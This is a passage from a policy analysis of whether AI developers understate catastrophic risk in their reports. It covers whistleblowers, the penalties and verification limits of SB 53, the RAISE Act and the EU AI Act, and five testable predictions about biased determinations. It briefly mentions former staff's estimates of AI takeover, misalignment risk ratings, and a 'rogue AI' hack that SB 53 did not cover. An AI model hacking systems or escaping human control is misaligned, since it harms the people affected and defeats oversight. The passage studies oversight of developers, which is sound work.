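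Staff who speak out make concealment harder. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that people who build AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Coxon and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified alongside Kokotajlo. At Chubu Electric, by contrast, managers tried to keep an employee from contacting the regulator, which received a tip only years later. In the reporting model from the first section, outspoken staff raise L, the penalty for a gap between the truth and the report.

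Their testimony is weaker evidence about whether particular risk determinations are wrong. Coxon thinks humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Those estimates are about the future of AI as a whole, whereas a risk report covers a company's current models. People who resign over safety are also likely to have higher estimates than colleagues who stay.

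### A reason to sound powerful

An AI developer may gain customers and investors by saying its model is capable enough to be dangerous, which counteracts the incentive to report a low risk. A bank, by contrast, gains nothing by telling its supervisor that its borrowers are likely to default.

The two incentives conflict less if the company claims that its model is very powerful and its safeguards work very well. Self-serving bias should then appear mostly in what developers say about their safeguards. This fits what happened in October, when METR accepted Anthropic's low rating for misalignment risk but trusted the models' limited capabilities more than the company's safeguards. However, safeguards are harder to test than capabilities, so honest researchers could overrate them too.

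### What the law penalises

Several laws now attach penalties to false or missing statements about AI risk.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty | Can officials test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | The law does not provide for it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not among its main provisions |
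| EU's AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Yes |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds they define themselves. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send a state office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

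That exemption protects most sincere bias. Suppose three defensible methods put a risk at 1%, 2% and 4%, and a company's staff honestly prefer the one that gives 1%. The state would struggle to show that their choice was unreasonable, even if the company always preferred the lowest figure. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the late changes to the bill. Even the original maximum would have been small compared with the $380 million in the example above.

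The penalty could also make companies say less. A reader of the online overview *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that a company may find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The compulsory summaries limit this problem, but a company could still stop volunteering the kind of detail that made Anthropic's August report useful.

New York's law closely follows California's, with a few differences. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office may write further reporting rules. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

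State officials don't necessarily check whether a developer's risk estimate is right. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as relying on companies' expertise while letting the government verify their claims. It adds that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models, but developers originally agreed to this voluntarily.

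SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, the law's first big test, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Late amendments had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

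SB 53's new whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. An engineer in another department who notices a misleading statement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) criticises these limits in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

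The EU comes closest to checking the estimate itself. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix problems and impose fines (Gao, *EU AI Regulation Enters a Phase of Real Enforcement*, 2026, in Chinese). A fine could also be large enough to matter. For Anthropic, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $138 million based on 2025 revenue, or nearly $1.4 billion based on a year at its recent quarterly rate.

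So far, the EU has limited capacity to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, including extra questions for those whose models pose the greatest risks, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice or by other means.

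### Five predictions that could fail

If AI developers' risk determinations have the same biases as those in the older cases, five patterns should appear as more determinations accumulate.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Supporting cases so far | Contrary cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinations cluster just under thresholds | Results spread evenly on both sides | One | One |
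| Developers loosen thresholds as models approach them | Changes tighten thresholds as often as they loosen them | One | Two |
| Public estimates are lower or vaguer than private ones | The two versions match | Two, both partial | None clear |
| Outsiders' estimates are higher than the firm's | Outsiders are below the firm as often as above it | One, by a small margin | Three reviews agreed with the firm's overall rating |
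| Gaps grow before a launch or when a firm needs money | Gaps are the same size at other times | None | One, partial |

All the supporting cases come from Anthropic in 2026, mostly from a single risk report, so they are not independent. They also partly reflect how much the company lets outsiders see.

The example of clustering is Anthropic's August estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, which fell just below the threshold of 2. But in 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards as a precaution. The Gujarat results give a rough idea of how much evidence a proper test would need. If developers' results fell just under the limit as often as the rechecked readings in Gujarat did (10%), there would be only about a 4% chance of five or more such results in 20 determinations. At the rate for auditors hired by the plants (37%), the chance would be about 91%.

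AI capabilities mostly rise, however, so an honest developer will also report estimates just below a threshold before crossing it. A developer that reported 1.9 several times in a row while independent measures kept rising would be more suspicious. The test also requires numerical thresholds, which most developers don't have. Developers that can easily loosen their thresholds may have no need to understate their estimates, so the absence of a cluster just below a threshold wouldn't show that the system works.

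Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons between February and July, which fits the second prediction. But in the same period it made its threshold for automated research stricter in some ways, and in April Google added lower warning levels for some risks. SB 53 will make this prediction easier to test because it requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Researchers could record how close the developer's best model was to each threshold at the time of the change.

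Only people who have seen both versions of a report can compare its public and private estimates. METR did this twice at Anthropic, and both times the public version was less informative but did not give a lower estimate. California officials could make the same comparison using the confidential summaries they receive, but the public could not, because SB 53 exempts those summaries from the state's public records law.

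METR put the acceleration in Anthropic's progress at about 2, barely above the company's own estimate. If outsiders' estimates were equally likely to be above or below the firm's, all five in a set of five comparisons would be above it only about 3% of the time. Five such results from different reviewers and companies would be fairly strong evidence that outsiders tend to give higher estimates than firms do. The former employees' estimates can't serve as comparisons, partly because, according to Gioino, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the New York City Council how large the risk was.

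Nobody has yet tested whether launches and fundraising widen the gaps between developers' estimates and those of outside reviewers. Anthropic published its vague sentence about acceleration in August, before it listed its shares, but it was more candid about the same threshold in the document it wrote for investors, so funding pressure may not explain the vagueness. OpenAI's possible listing in 2027 would allow a better test. Outside reviewers could assess its models before, during and after the offering to see whether their estimates differed more from the company's when it most needed investors' money.
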